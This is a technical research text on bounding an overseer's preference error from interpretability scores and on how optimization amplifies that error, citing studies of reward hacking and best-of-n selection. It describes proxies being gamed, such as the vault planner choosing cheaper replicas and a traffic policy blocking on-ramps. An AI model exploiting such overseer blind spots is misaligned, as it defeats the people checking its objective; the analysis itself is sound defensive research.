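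Whether a difference is "only stored" depends on the inputs tested. The sums 9 and 21 often lead Llama to the same month, so someone who tested only correctly answered month questions might conclude that Llama doesn't use the difference between them. In an addition prompt, the same two states produce different numbers. The base inputs for within-cell swaps should therefore come from several tasks, including those where the overseer plans to rely on the coarse preferences.

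None of the experiments on BERT, Llama or the cities measured a value readout. They show that networks keep and use finer distinctions than a coarse variable records, but not that any objective depends on those distinctions. The closest evidence is Berg and Kaiser's experiment, in which a hidden activation pattern shifted a model's later choices between two zones while the visible text stayed the same. An overseer who described the situation by its text alone would have put both versions in one cell, even though the model's preferences between the zones would have differed within that cell.

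## Turning an agreement score into a bound on preference error

Within-cell swaps can reveal particular errors in the overseer's preferences, but an overseer also wants to know how much error an overall agreement score, such as 98%, allows. That depends on which output the researchers compared, how close outputs had to be to count as a match, and how large a mismatch could be. We derived the bounds below, except where we name a source.

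### Average error

Suppose the researchers took the score on the value readout. In each test they compare the network's readout with the overseer's value for the coarse state, and they count a match if the two differ by at most a tolerance *t*. Let ε be the share of tests without a match, so that IIA is 1 − ε. If all the values, the network's and the overseer's, lie within a range of width *B*, then no mismatch can exceed *B*. Matching tests contribute an error of at most *t* and the others at most *B*, so

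mean error ≤ (1 − ε)*t* + ε*B* ≤ *t* + ε*B*.

With "occupied" valued at 1 and "empty" at 0, the vault's value score was 98%. That score counted only exact matches, so *t* is 0, and all values lie between 0 and 1, so *B* is 1. The bound is therefore 0.02, a little higher than the true average error of 0.016, because it allows for the network valuing replicas at 0 when it actually values them at 0.2.

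The bound is reliable only if *B* is correct. If the network valued replicas at −50, IIA would stay the same, but *B* would be 51 and the bound would be 1.02, which is also the true average error. The overseer can't estimate *B* from the largest mismatch in the tests, because the tests may have missed the worst state. Some readouts, such as a probability or a rating on a fixed scale, have limits by construction. Log odds have no limits, so an overseer who uses them has to cap them, and the bound then covers only the capped values.

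The choice of tolerance also matters. When the overseer values "occupied" at its ordinary average of 0.983, the scores we found earlier give these bounds:

| Tolerance *t* | IIA | Bound on the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |

The true mean error is 0.031 in every row, so a perfect score can give almost as weak a bound as a very low one. An overseer who has the raw readouts can average the errors instead. The bound is mainly useful for interpreting someone else's published score, if they also report the tolerance.

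### Rankings

With *t* = 0, the score also bounds how often the coarse preferences misrank two options. Suppose each option leads to a state drawn at random from the tested distribution. If the network's readout equals the overseer's value for both states, the overseer ranks them as the network does. A misranking therefore requires a mismatch on at least one state, which has probability at most ε + ε = 2ε.

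In the vault this gives a bound of 4%. The true error rate is 3.6%, the share of random pairs that contain one genuine diamond and one replica, which the overseer ranks equally. The bound holds only for random pairs, so it doesn't apply to options selected for their high coarse value.

A positive tolerance weakens this result considerably. Two readouts can each be off by *t* in opposite directions, so the order is certain only if the overseer's values differ by more than 2*t*. The probability of a misranking is then at most 2ε plus the share of pairs whose coarse values are within 2*t* of each other. That share includes every pair from the same cell, which in the vault is 85% of random pairs, so the bound rises to at least 89%. A more informative bound counts only the misranked pairs whose coarse values differ by more than 2*t*, which make up at most 2ε of all pairs.

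### Scores on tokens and on behaviour

Researchers usually compute IIA from the network's most likely token, so a match shows that the right token has the highest logit, but not by how much. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) also use a graded score. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers and patched activations from one prompt into another. They then measured how far the patch moved the difference between the two answers' logits, as a share of the gap in that difference between the two unpatched runs.

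The scores can disagree. Suppose this difference is −4 on the base and +4 on the source. Under IIA, a patch that brings it to +0.1 is a success and one that brings it to −0.1 is a failure, although their graded scores are 51% and 49%. A patch that brings it to +4 counts the same as one that brings it to +0.1, so IIA could be 100% even if the readout were off by 3.9 in every test.

*Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) uses a measure better suited to the bound. For each prompt, it fixes the reference answer token and its strongest rival before the intervention. The readout is the difference between their logits, and a prediction's error is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual change in that readout. Fixing the rival prevents the readout from jumping when a different token becomes the strongest rival. The measure also works on questions that the model answers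 wrongly.

A score on behaviour alone has the same problem as a score on the most likely token. Putting the vault's 100% score for the camera prediction into the formulas would suggest that the preferences contain no error and never misrank anything, but that score didn't include the value readout.

The exception is a test in which the behaviour is a choice between two options. The share of choices that the coarse preferences mispredict then directly estimates how often they misrank the tested pairs. It doesn't show how strongly the network prefers one option to the other.

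### Average and worst-case abstraction

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) starts with a worst-case measure of error. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if the two sides of the commuting condition differ by at most α for every allowed intervention and every setting of the background factors. The abstraction is exact when α is 0.

With "occupied" valued at 1, α is 0.8 in the vault, even though IIA is 98%. In general, an IIA below 100% can't rule out a worst-case error of *B*, because a single failing test could be off by that much. If IIA is 100% over every possible test, not just a sample, the worst-case error is at most *t*.

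Measuring error by the worst case can also be too strict. Beckers and colleagues note that the purpose of an abstraction is often to exclude rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest so that the average is 70°F. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out each coarse intervention. One of their measures averages the error over those ways for each coarse intervention, then takes the largest average. Another gives the probability that the error is at least β, for people who care more about serious errors than small ones.

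We calculated these measures for the vault, using the ordinary mix of fine states:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Largest error for any fine state | 0.8 |
| Average error for the worst coarse value | 0.017 |
| Probability of an error of at least 0.5 for the worst coarse value | 2.2% |
| Average error over all tests | 0.016 |

The last row is an instance of the three-part definition by Geiger and colleagues, with absolute difference as the distance and the average as the statistic. In their example, a fine model adds two whole numbers, and a coarse model rounds each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding them. For 12 + 15, the fine sum rounds down to 20 and the coarse sum is 20. For 17 + 15, the fine sum rounds down to 30 but the coarse sum is still 20.

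The coarse model is off by 10 when the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens in 45% of cases, and is otherwise exactly right. So the pair of models has an IIA of 55%, an average error of 4.5 and a worst-case error of 10. If we use the worst-case error as *B*, then ε*B* = 0.45 × 10 = 4.5, which is exactly the average error.

Geiger and colleagues say that the choice of measure depends on the situation, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs but not others. We would use the worst-case error wherever one large error could be disastrous. An overseer who knows only the average error *m* can still bound the share of large errors, because Markov's inequality implies that at most a share *m*/β of tests can have an error of β or more. In the vault example, an average error of 0.016 and a threshold of 0.8 give a bound of 2%, which is exactly the share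 of replicas.

### Rare cells

An overall score can also hide a coarse value that is wrong every time. All the failures could be in one cell. If that cell accounts for a share *p* of the tests, its failure rate could be as high as ε/*p*, capped at 100%. With an IIA of 98%, up to 25% of the tests on "empty" could fail, because that cell accounts for only 8% of ordinary inputs. In a cell that accounts for 2% or less, every test could fail.

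Suppose the overseer learns about replicas and makes "replica" a third category, but values it at 1, the same as a genuine diamond. The network's readout is 0.2 for every state in that category, so the overseer is wrong about all of them. IIA is still 98% and the average error is still 0.016, but the average error for the worst coarse value, the second measure in the table above, rises from 0.017 to 0.8. So the overseer should ask for a separate score for each category.

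### Patched states and natural ones

The bounds apply to the states that the tests produce, which may include states that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that such states are hard to avoid when patching only part of the activations. If the natural states fill a disc of radius *r* centred at zero, taking the first coordinate from (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc. The same problem arises for every convex shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

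Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the natural and patched distributions assign to the same set of states. The failure rate on natural states is then at most ε + δ, so their mean error is at most *t* + (ε + δ)*B*. If the patched states never occur naturally, δ is 1, and the overseer learns nothing from the bound.

With 50 possible inputs there are 2,500 ordered pairs, and the base and the source are the same input in only 50 of them, or 2%. So the overseer's value could in principle be wrong on every unpatched run while IIA over all pairs was 98%. To check for this, one can also run the network without patches and measure the preference error there directly. The patched runs are still needed to test whether the readout follows the coarse variable when that variable changes.

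IIA is a poor indicator of whether patched states are natural. In an artificial task, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with two different losses and got IIAs of 0.997 and 0.9988. The distance between the patched states as a group and the natural ones was 0.032 with the first loss and 0.007 with the second. When they applied the learned directions to classes left out of training, IIA tended to be lower where the distance was greater.

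Discarding the most unusual patched states requires a threshold, and a fixed one is hard to justify. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the natural average exceeds 2. Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction, but it also grows with the number of dimensions *d*, so a typical natural state is itself about √*d* from the average.

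A better threshold might not be enough either. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew which interventions succeeded only because of the pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying those successes, because they tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Mahalanobis distance did better than chance for GPT-2 but not for Qwen2.5-7B.

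Liu and Chen's own check restricts each neuron in the later layers to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the network's preference for that answer disappears. In unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. To be cautious, an overseer could count these as failures, which would raise ε from 2% to about 2.8%.

However, the check can miss most false successes. With hidden pathways present, it detected 80% to 94% of them when the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. So the 0.8% isn't an upper limit on all false successes. Liu and Chen also scored only which of two answers the model preferred, so their figures don't show how much the patches distorted a value readout.

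### Upper limits instead of point estimates

So far we have treated ε as known, but researchers can only estimate it from a sample. If they run 1,000 tests and none fails, the estimate is 0, which would make the bound equal to *t*. The true failure rate could still be positive. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit of

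ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 1,000 tests this is 0.3%. With exact matches and *B* = 1, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the mean error is at most 0.003 and that the coarse preferences misrank at most 0.6% of random pairs. If *B* were 51, the limit on the mean error would be about 0.15. The worst-case error could still be as large as *B*, because 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing a kind of state that occurs once in 1,000 inputs.

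The same correction applies when some tests fail. If 20 of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate of ε is 2%, but the exact binomial upper limit is about 2.9%. The vault's bound on the mean error would then be 0.029 instead of 0.02.

For a rare cell, the limit depends on the number of tests in that cell. A cell that makes up 2% of ordinary inputs gets only about 20 of 1,000 tests. If none of those fails, the cell's failure rate could still be 14%. To lower that limit to 0.3%, the researchers would need 1,000 tests without a failure, all with sources from that cell. If the overseer wants 95% confidence in the limits for ten cells at once, each limit can have only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, which raises the limit from 1,000 such tests per cell to about 0.5%.

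All these limits require independent tests, and reusing inputs breaks that condition. Researchers can make 1,024 ordered pairs from 32 inputs, but in the vault only the source affects the result, so those pairs contain just 32 independent observations. The correct upper limit is therefore 8.9%, not the 0.3% that 1,024 independent tests would support. There is a 52% chance that none of the 32 inputs contains a replica, in which case all 1,024 tests would pass.

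## How optimization enlarges the preference error

A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs covers states that arise without anyone trying to produce them. When a person or program uses the coarse preferences to choose among options, the choices change which states arise. If those choices favor states that the overseer overvalues, errors that were rare on ordinary inputs become common.

### Replicas that cost slightly less

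Suppose a planner for the vault draws *n* plans at random, with the ordinary mix of outcomes, and carries out the one it values most. It values an occupied vault at 1 and an empty one at 0, then subtracts a small cost. Plans that leave a replica in the vault cost slightly less than plans that keep the genuine diamond, so the planner picks a replica whenever it has drawn one. The chance that it draws at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The table leaves out the costs, which can be as small as we like.

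| Plans drawn (*n*) | Replica chosen | Average coarse value | Average value readout | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 1.000 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 1.000 | 0.306 | 0.694 |

Choosing between two plans helps, because the planner then almost always avoids an empty vault. With seven or more plans to choose from, the result is worse than carrying out a random plan. The coarse value stays near 1 throughout, so an overseer who monitors only that number would not notice the decline.

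A batch of ten plans almost certainly includes one that keeps the genuine diamond. For batches of ten or more, the overstatement nearly equals the regret, which is the value the planner loses by following the coarse preferences, as measured by the network's own objective.

A larger search does harm when a second consideration, here cost, separates the fine states within a cell and favours the worse ones. If all plans cost the same and the planner broke ties at random, replicas would make up 2.2% of the occupied vaults it chose, whatever the value of *n*, and the cell's average value would remain accurate. If genuine diamonds were the cheaper option, more search would eliminate the replicas. We expect the harmful case to be common, because imitations are usually cheaper than what they imitate.

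### How far selection can multiply a rare error

Suppose the search makes no state more than *W* times as likely as it was in the tests. Mismatches made up a share ε of the tests, so they make up at most *W*ε of the selected states. Matching states are still within the tolerance *t*, and no mismatch exceeds *B*, so

mean error ≤ *t* + *W*ε*B*.

With *W* = 1, this is the bound for unoptimized choices.

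When the planner picks the best of *n* draws, *W* is at most *n*. The planner can pick a state only if that state appears among the draws, and the chance of this is at most *n* times its chance of appearing in one draw. For ten plans in the vault, the bound is 10 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.2, and the true error is 0.146. For 100 plans, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

Keeping mistaken choices below 1% in a search over *n* plans requires *n*ε to be at most 0.01. Since *N* tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*N* on ε, this takes about 300*n* such tests, or 30,000 for a search over 100 plans and 3 million for a search over 10,000. With fewer tests, the search can run into errors that the tests missed. For example, a state that occurs once in 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of being missing from 1,000 tests but a 63% chance of appearing at least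 once in a search over 10,000 plans.

No number of tests gives such a bound for states the tests never reach, because *W* is then infinite. A planner that composes new plans can produce these states, and so can a training process that changes the network, but picking among random draws from the tested distribution can't.

*W* depends only on the state whose probability grows the most, so the bound can be very pessimistic. The chi-squared divergence averages the growth instead. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of state *s* in the tests and *Q*(*s*) its probability after selection. Then

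χ² = Σ *Q*(*s*)² / *P*(*s*) − 1,

which is 0 if selection changes nothing. To bound the share of mismatches after selection, write each *Q*(*s*) as the product of *Q*(*s*)/√*P*(*s*) and √*P*(*s*), and sum over the mismatched states. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Here the first sum of squares is at most 1 + χ² and the second is ε, so

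mean error ≤ *t* + *B*√((1 + χ²)ε).

An overseer who has the raw readouts can use the mean squared error *m* from the tests in the same way, which gives

mean error ≤ √((1 + χ²)*m*).

In the vault, *m* is 0.02 × 0.8² = 0.0128. We calculated all three bounds for the planner:

| Plans drawn | True mean error | Bound from *W* = *n* | Chi-squared bound from the score | Chi-squared bound from squared errors |
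|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.146 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.694 | none below 1 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The simple bound is best when there is little or no selection, and the chi-squared bounds are better under heavy selection. To use them, the overseer must estimate how likely the selected states were in the tests, which is difficult for rare states.

A worst-case error gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken as the search grows. Suppose the coarse value of every option is within δ of its fine value. Let *a* be the option the planner chooses and *b* the best option by the network's objective. The fine value of *b* is at most its coarse value plus δ. The coarse value of *b* is no higher than that of *a*, because the planner chooses by coarse value. The coarse value of *a* is at most its fine value plus δ, so the regret is at most 2δ. If the overseer values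 "occupied" at the midpoint, 0.6, then δ is 0.4 and the regret can reach 0.8, which is exactly the loss when the planner takes a replica instead of a genuine diamond.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers apply the same kind of selection to language models by generating *n* answers to a question and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this method for a reward model whose mean squared error on ordinary answers is *e*². Their bound on the regret has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/*n*, because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows as √(*n* *e*²), because the batch is also more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates. The growing term matches the chi-squared bound, since 1 + χ² is at most *n* for this kind of selection.

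They also prove that the regret grows at this rate on some problems, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best choice of *n*, the method can only guarantee a regret proportional to about *e*^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves one proportional to *e*. If *e* is 0.01, these regrets are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

Huang and colleagues reach the better rate with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It picks an answer at random instead of always returning the top-scoring one. Each answer's chance of being picked is proportional to its original probability times the amount by which its score exceeds a threshold. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, and its guarantee doesn't worsen as *n* grows.

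They tested both methods on the small language model Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 answers per question. On school mathematics problems, choosing the answer that the smallest of four reward models scored highest lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, choosing the top answer raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were within the margin of error, and the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that worked best. The pessimistic method seems to matter most when the reward model is poor.

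### Low test error with high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) study the same problem for reward models in general. They ask how bad a policy (a rule for choosing actions) can be if it is optimal for a reward model with low test error. They measure error as a share of the range of true rewards and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call the combination of low test error and high regret an error-regret mismatch.

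Their positive theorem covers test distributions that give every combination of state and action some probability. For any regret limit *L*, there is then a test error small enough to guarantee a regret below *L*. It is sufficient for the error to be less than

((1 − γ)/√2) × (range of total rewards / range of single rewards) × *p*_min × *L*.

Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now, and *p*_min is the probability of the rarest combination. The bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

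If the vault planner can pick any of the three states at every step, the formula reduces to *p*_min*L*/√2, where *p*_min is the 2% share of replicas. Guaranteeing a regret below 0.1 would require a mean error below 0.0014, but the overseer's mean error is 0.016. That is too large to guarantee even a regret below 0.8, which would require an error below 0.011, and a planner that always picks the replica has a regret of 0.8. For a language model, the rarest answers are so improbable that the required error is unattainable.

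The negative theorem assumes a fixed permitted error *e*. If a bad policy, meaning one with regret of at least *L*, does only things that have a total probability of less than *e* in the tests, then some reward model passes the test and makes that policy optimal. This model is the true reward, raised on the rare states that the policy visits. If there are at least 1/*e* bad policies (100 for a permitted error of 1%) and no two of them visit the same states, every test distribution is unsafe because it can't cover them all.

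In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that could answer a harmful request in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would be rare in the training data, so a reward model could overrate them without noticeably raising its error, and a policy trained on that reward model could learn to give them.

These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. We think this limitation matters less for coarse preferences, because they overvalue any rare, bad state in a good cell even without an unlucky training run.

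Fluri and colleagues also show that the problem persists when developers penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy, as they usually do when training language models on human feedback. If the reference policy rarely takes the bad actions, the tests rarely cover them, and the reward model can overrate them enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Penalizing departures from ordinary behaviour

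A penalty can work better if its strength reflects how unreliable the reward is. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a proxy reward that has a correlation *r* with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. A policy optimized for speed makes autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait.

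They prove that, for any policy that stays within the states and actions the base policy visits,

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

The gains are relative to the base policy, σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy, and χ² compares what the two policies visit. In the vault, the coarse value is the proxy and the value readout is the true reward, and their correlation on ordinary inputs is 0.92. We calculate that the theorem then guarantees an improvement over a random plan when the planner chooses among two to six plans, but not among seven or more. In this example, the actual improvement also stops at seven plans.

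Their method maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy√(1 − *r*²) × √χ². If a reward model greatly overrates some rare states, its standard deviation rises and its correlation falls, so the penalty gets stronger. The counterexamples of Fluri and colleagues keep the penalty's strength fixed.

Developers of language models usually penalize the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. If a policy makes an outcome 1,000 times as likely, the value averaged for that outcome is about 7 in the KL divergence and about 1,000 in χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that policies reach, as well as the actions they choose. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step chose actions similar to the base policy's but led to very different glucose levels.

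The table gives the true reward in their five environments, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions visited | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
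| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the base policy. The chi-squared penalty prevented this in all five environments, although in the pandemic simulation it achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The results are medians of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Choosing the strength this way requires measuring the true reward, which an overseer with a value readout could do on a sample.

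The method uses a second network, the discriminator, to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the base policy does. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) later observed that the resulting policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never reaches, where the guarantee doesn't apply. They attribute this to too little training of the discriminator, and training it for longer greatly reduced these visits.

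They also change the training objective. Of all the rewards that have the same correlation with the proxy, they find the one on which the policy does worst and train the policy to maximize that reward. Their policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's. Their lower bound is also slightly tighter. For ten plans in the vault, it guarantees an average readout of 0.854, which is the true figure, while the earlier theorem guarantees 0.852.

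The method still requires a value for *r*, which Liu and colleagues chose by trying several. Rare states also remain a problem. They detected no visits to states outside the base policy's range in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed rare events. Similarly, a discriminator that can't tell replicas from genuine diamonds would underestimate χ² in the vault.

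### Sequences of decisions

When one decision leads to another, merging two equally valuable states can lead to a worse choice. Suppose the genuine diamond is behind either the left or the right door of the vault, and the agent has to open one. Both states have the same value, because the best action in each obtains the diamond. An agent that knows only that the vault is "occupied" has to guess which door to open.

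The number that matters is therefore the action value, which is the total discounted reward from taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards. In *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) consider merging states whose action values differ by at most η for every action. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that plans on the merged states loses at most

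2η / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three steps. First, action values calculated on the merged states are within η/(1 − γ) of the true ones. Second, choosing the best action by these values loses at most 2η/(1 − γ) in one decision, by the same argument that gave a regret of 2δ. Third, the agent can lose this much at every step, so the discounted losses add up to at most 2η/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.95, the bound is 800η, and the largest possible total reward is 20. An η of 0.01 permits a loss of up to 8, and an η of 0.025 permits the loss of everything. If the merged states are instead known only to have rewards and transition probabilities within η of each other, the bound becomes

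2η(1 + γ(*S* − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where *S* is the number of fine states. For 100 states, η would have to be below about 0.000013 for this to mean anything. Most causal abstraction tests provide something closer to this second kind of evidence, because they compare a state's effects on a few listed outputs and not the long-run value of every action.

Actual losses can be much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues tried merging states by their action values in a task where a taxi delivers passengers, with γ = 0.95. For η between 0.02 and 0.025, merging reduced the number of states with no loss of value. Above that range the value dropped sharply, which they attribute to merging states that the taxi must tell apart to finish the job. In a randomly generated problem with many nearly optimal policies, the value declined gradually.

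An overseer can avoid this additional loss by letting the network plan with its fine states and replacing only its objective with the coarse reward. If the coarse reward at each step is within δ of the fine one, any policy's total reward changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). As a share of the largest possible total, the bound is 2δ, the same as for a single choice.

### Limiting the search, retesting and training for shifts

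The simplest precaution is to limit the search to a size that the tests support. One way is to draw fewer options. Another is to use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top share *q* of options instead of taking the best one. No state can then become more than 1/*q* times as likely. If the vault planner picked at random from its top 10% of plans, replicas would make up 20% of its choices, the most this limit allows. Any such limit gives up some of the benefit of searching, and works only if everyone who uses the preferences keeps to it.

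We think retesting on the options that the search selects is the most useful remedy, because selection makes the errors easier to find. When the planner chooses among ten options, 15 selected options have a 95% chance of including a replica, while it takes 149 ordinary inputs to reach the same chance. When it chooses among 100, two selected options have a 98% chance. If 300 selected options all pass, the overseer can be 95% confident that the coarse preferences are wrong about at most 1% of selections, whatever the size of the search. If each search covers *n* options, the planner still has to draw 300*n*, but the overseer tests only the 300 selected.

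The result applies only to the search that produced those options. The overseer has to retest whenever the number of draws, the costs or the network changes. If developers train on the results, the search also begins to optimize against the retest.

It may also be possible to make the abstraction itself less sensitive to changes in distribution. In *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026) learn an abstraction map by minimizing its worst error over every distribution of the background factors within a chosen radius of the observed one. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A radius of zero gives an ordinary abstraction fitted to one distribution, and an unlimited radius approaches Beckers and Halpern's requirement that the condition hold under every distribution.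 They prove an upper limit on the error anywhere within the radius. This limit grows with the radius and with the error on the original data.

They tested the method by adding random noise to the data. For images of coloured digits, the average error was 215 with a radius chosen using their theory and 48 with the best radius they tried. With a radius of zero, the error was 22,201, and the best competing method had an error of 471. On data from battery manufacturing, the errors were 297 and 268, compared with 320 for a radius of zero, but the standard deviations were all above 140. In linear simulations with little or no noise, the robust maps did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

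The method requires linear abstraction maps, known causal graphs and a known correspondence between interventions, and the experiments didn't include a language model. Random noise is also a much easier test than a search that favours the overseer's errors. The guarantee covers deliberate shifts, but only within the radius. Choosing the best of 100 plans raises the share of replicas from 2% to 87%. A radius large enough to include that change would probably require a map too cautious to be very useful on ordinary inputs.

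## Repairing or replacing a coarse variable that fails

When "occupied" fails on the value readout, the overseer can keep the category and assign it the cell's average value, or limit the search that uses it. Both options leave replicas and real diamonds in the same cell. The overseer can make a more thorough repair by restricting the claim to inputs where it holds, redrawing the category, or retraining the network to fit the category.

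### Restricting the claim

An IIA of 80% could mean that the coarse model is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right about most inputs and useless for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a four-step method for telling these apart:

1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the network gets right.
2. Find a candidate location for the coarse variable, using DAS or whole-state patching.
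3. Swap that location between every pair of sampled inputs, in both directions. Link two inputs if the network matches the coarse model both times, then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

If every pair of inputs in a bucket were linked, the coarse model would be exactly right for all swaps within it. Finding the largest such bucket is too slow in general, so the search starts with the inputs that have the most links and adds others one at a time.

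They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on a logic task whose answer is "(*A* and *B*) or *C*". The coarse model's only variable was the answer, and DAS gave it an IIA of about 0.78 at one early location. Bucketing divided the inputs by whether *A* and *B* were both true. When they aren't both true, the answer is *C*, so a location that holds only *C* appears to hold the answer. We calculate that such a location would have an overall IIA of about 0.81 if *A*, *B* and *C* are independent and each true half the time.

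The researchers then made "*A* and *B*" a variable of its own and repeated the procedure, which separated *A* from *B*. The result matched the formula above and ruled out an equivalent one, "(*A* or *C*) and (*B* or *C*)". Bucketing can therefore both limit a bad coarse model and suggest a better one.

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about who had filled what. The coarse variable was the position of the relevant statement, and only 24% of pairs had a link. The variable worked well for the first three statements and the last one, but poorly for the six in between. A classifier that used only the position picked out a bucket with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98%, but its boundary is harder to describe in words.

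In the third experiment, the researchers looked for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B, but IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. Bucketing produced one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. We would discount those scores because, when two cities share a language, the coarse model predicts that a swap changes nothing, so a location with no effect would also pass. The researchers conclude that the directions separate a few major languages but don't represent language in general. An overseer should check that each bucket contains several values of the coarse variable.

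In the vault, with "occupied" valued at 1, every pair that includes a replica fails in at least one direction. The good bucket therefore contains the genuine diamonds and the empty vaults, which together make up 98% of ordinary inputs, and the overseer's values are exactly right for those inputs. To rely on this, the overseer needs a classifier that rejects replicas. If the classifier catches 95% of them and misses the rest at random, a planner that draws 100 plans will choose a replica about 10% of the time instead of 87%. But a planner that composes its own plans might find the kinds of replica that the classifier misses.

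### Splitting the cell by its effects

Causal feature learning builds categories from the fine states instead of starting with the overseer's. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, group images by their effect on a target behaviour *T*. Two images *i* and *j* belong together if

*P*(*T* | set the image to *i*) = *P*(*T* | set the image to *j*).

In one example, a horizontal bar in an image makes the behaviour more likely. A hidden factor also makes the behaviour more likely and puts vertical bars in the image. Both kinds of bar predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar by hand doesn't change it. The method therefore groups images only by whether they contain a horizontal bar.

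A sequel, *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015), proves that this kind of grouping is the coarsest one that loses no information about effects. When the target is the value readout *u*, two fine states share a cell exactly when setting the network to either gives the same readout, so *u* is constant on every cell, as lossless preferences require. The grouping can't be any coarser, because merging any two cells would combine states with different values.

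In the vault example, this gives three cells: genuine diamond (value 1), replica (0.2) and empty vault (0). If the target were the camera prediction instead, the method would return the original two cells, "occupied" and "empty".

The coarsest grouping isn't always sensible, because the states in a cell may have nothing in common except their value. If the network valued replicas at 0, they would share a cell with empty vaults. Preferences over such cells only restate the network's objective. We would instead split each of the overseer's categories by value, which gives the coarsest grouping that keeps those categories separate and carries the objective.

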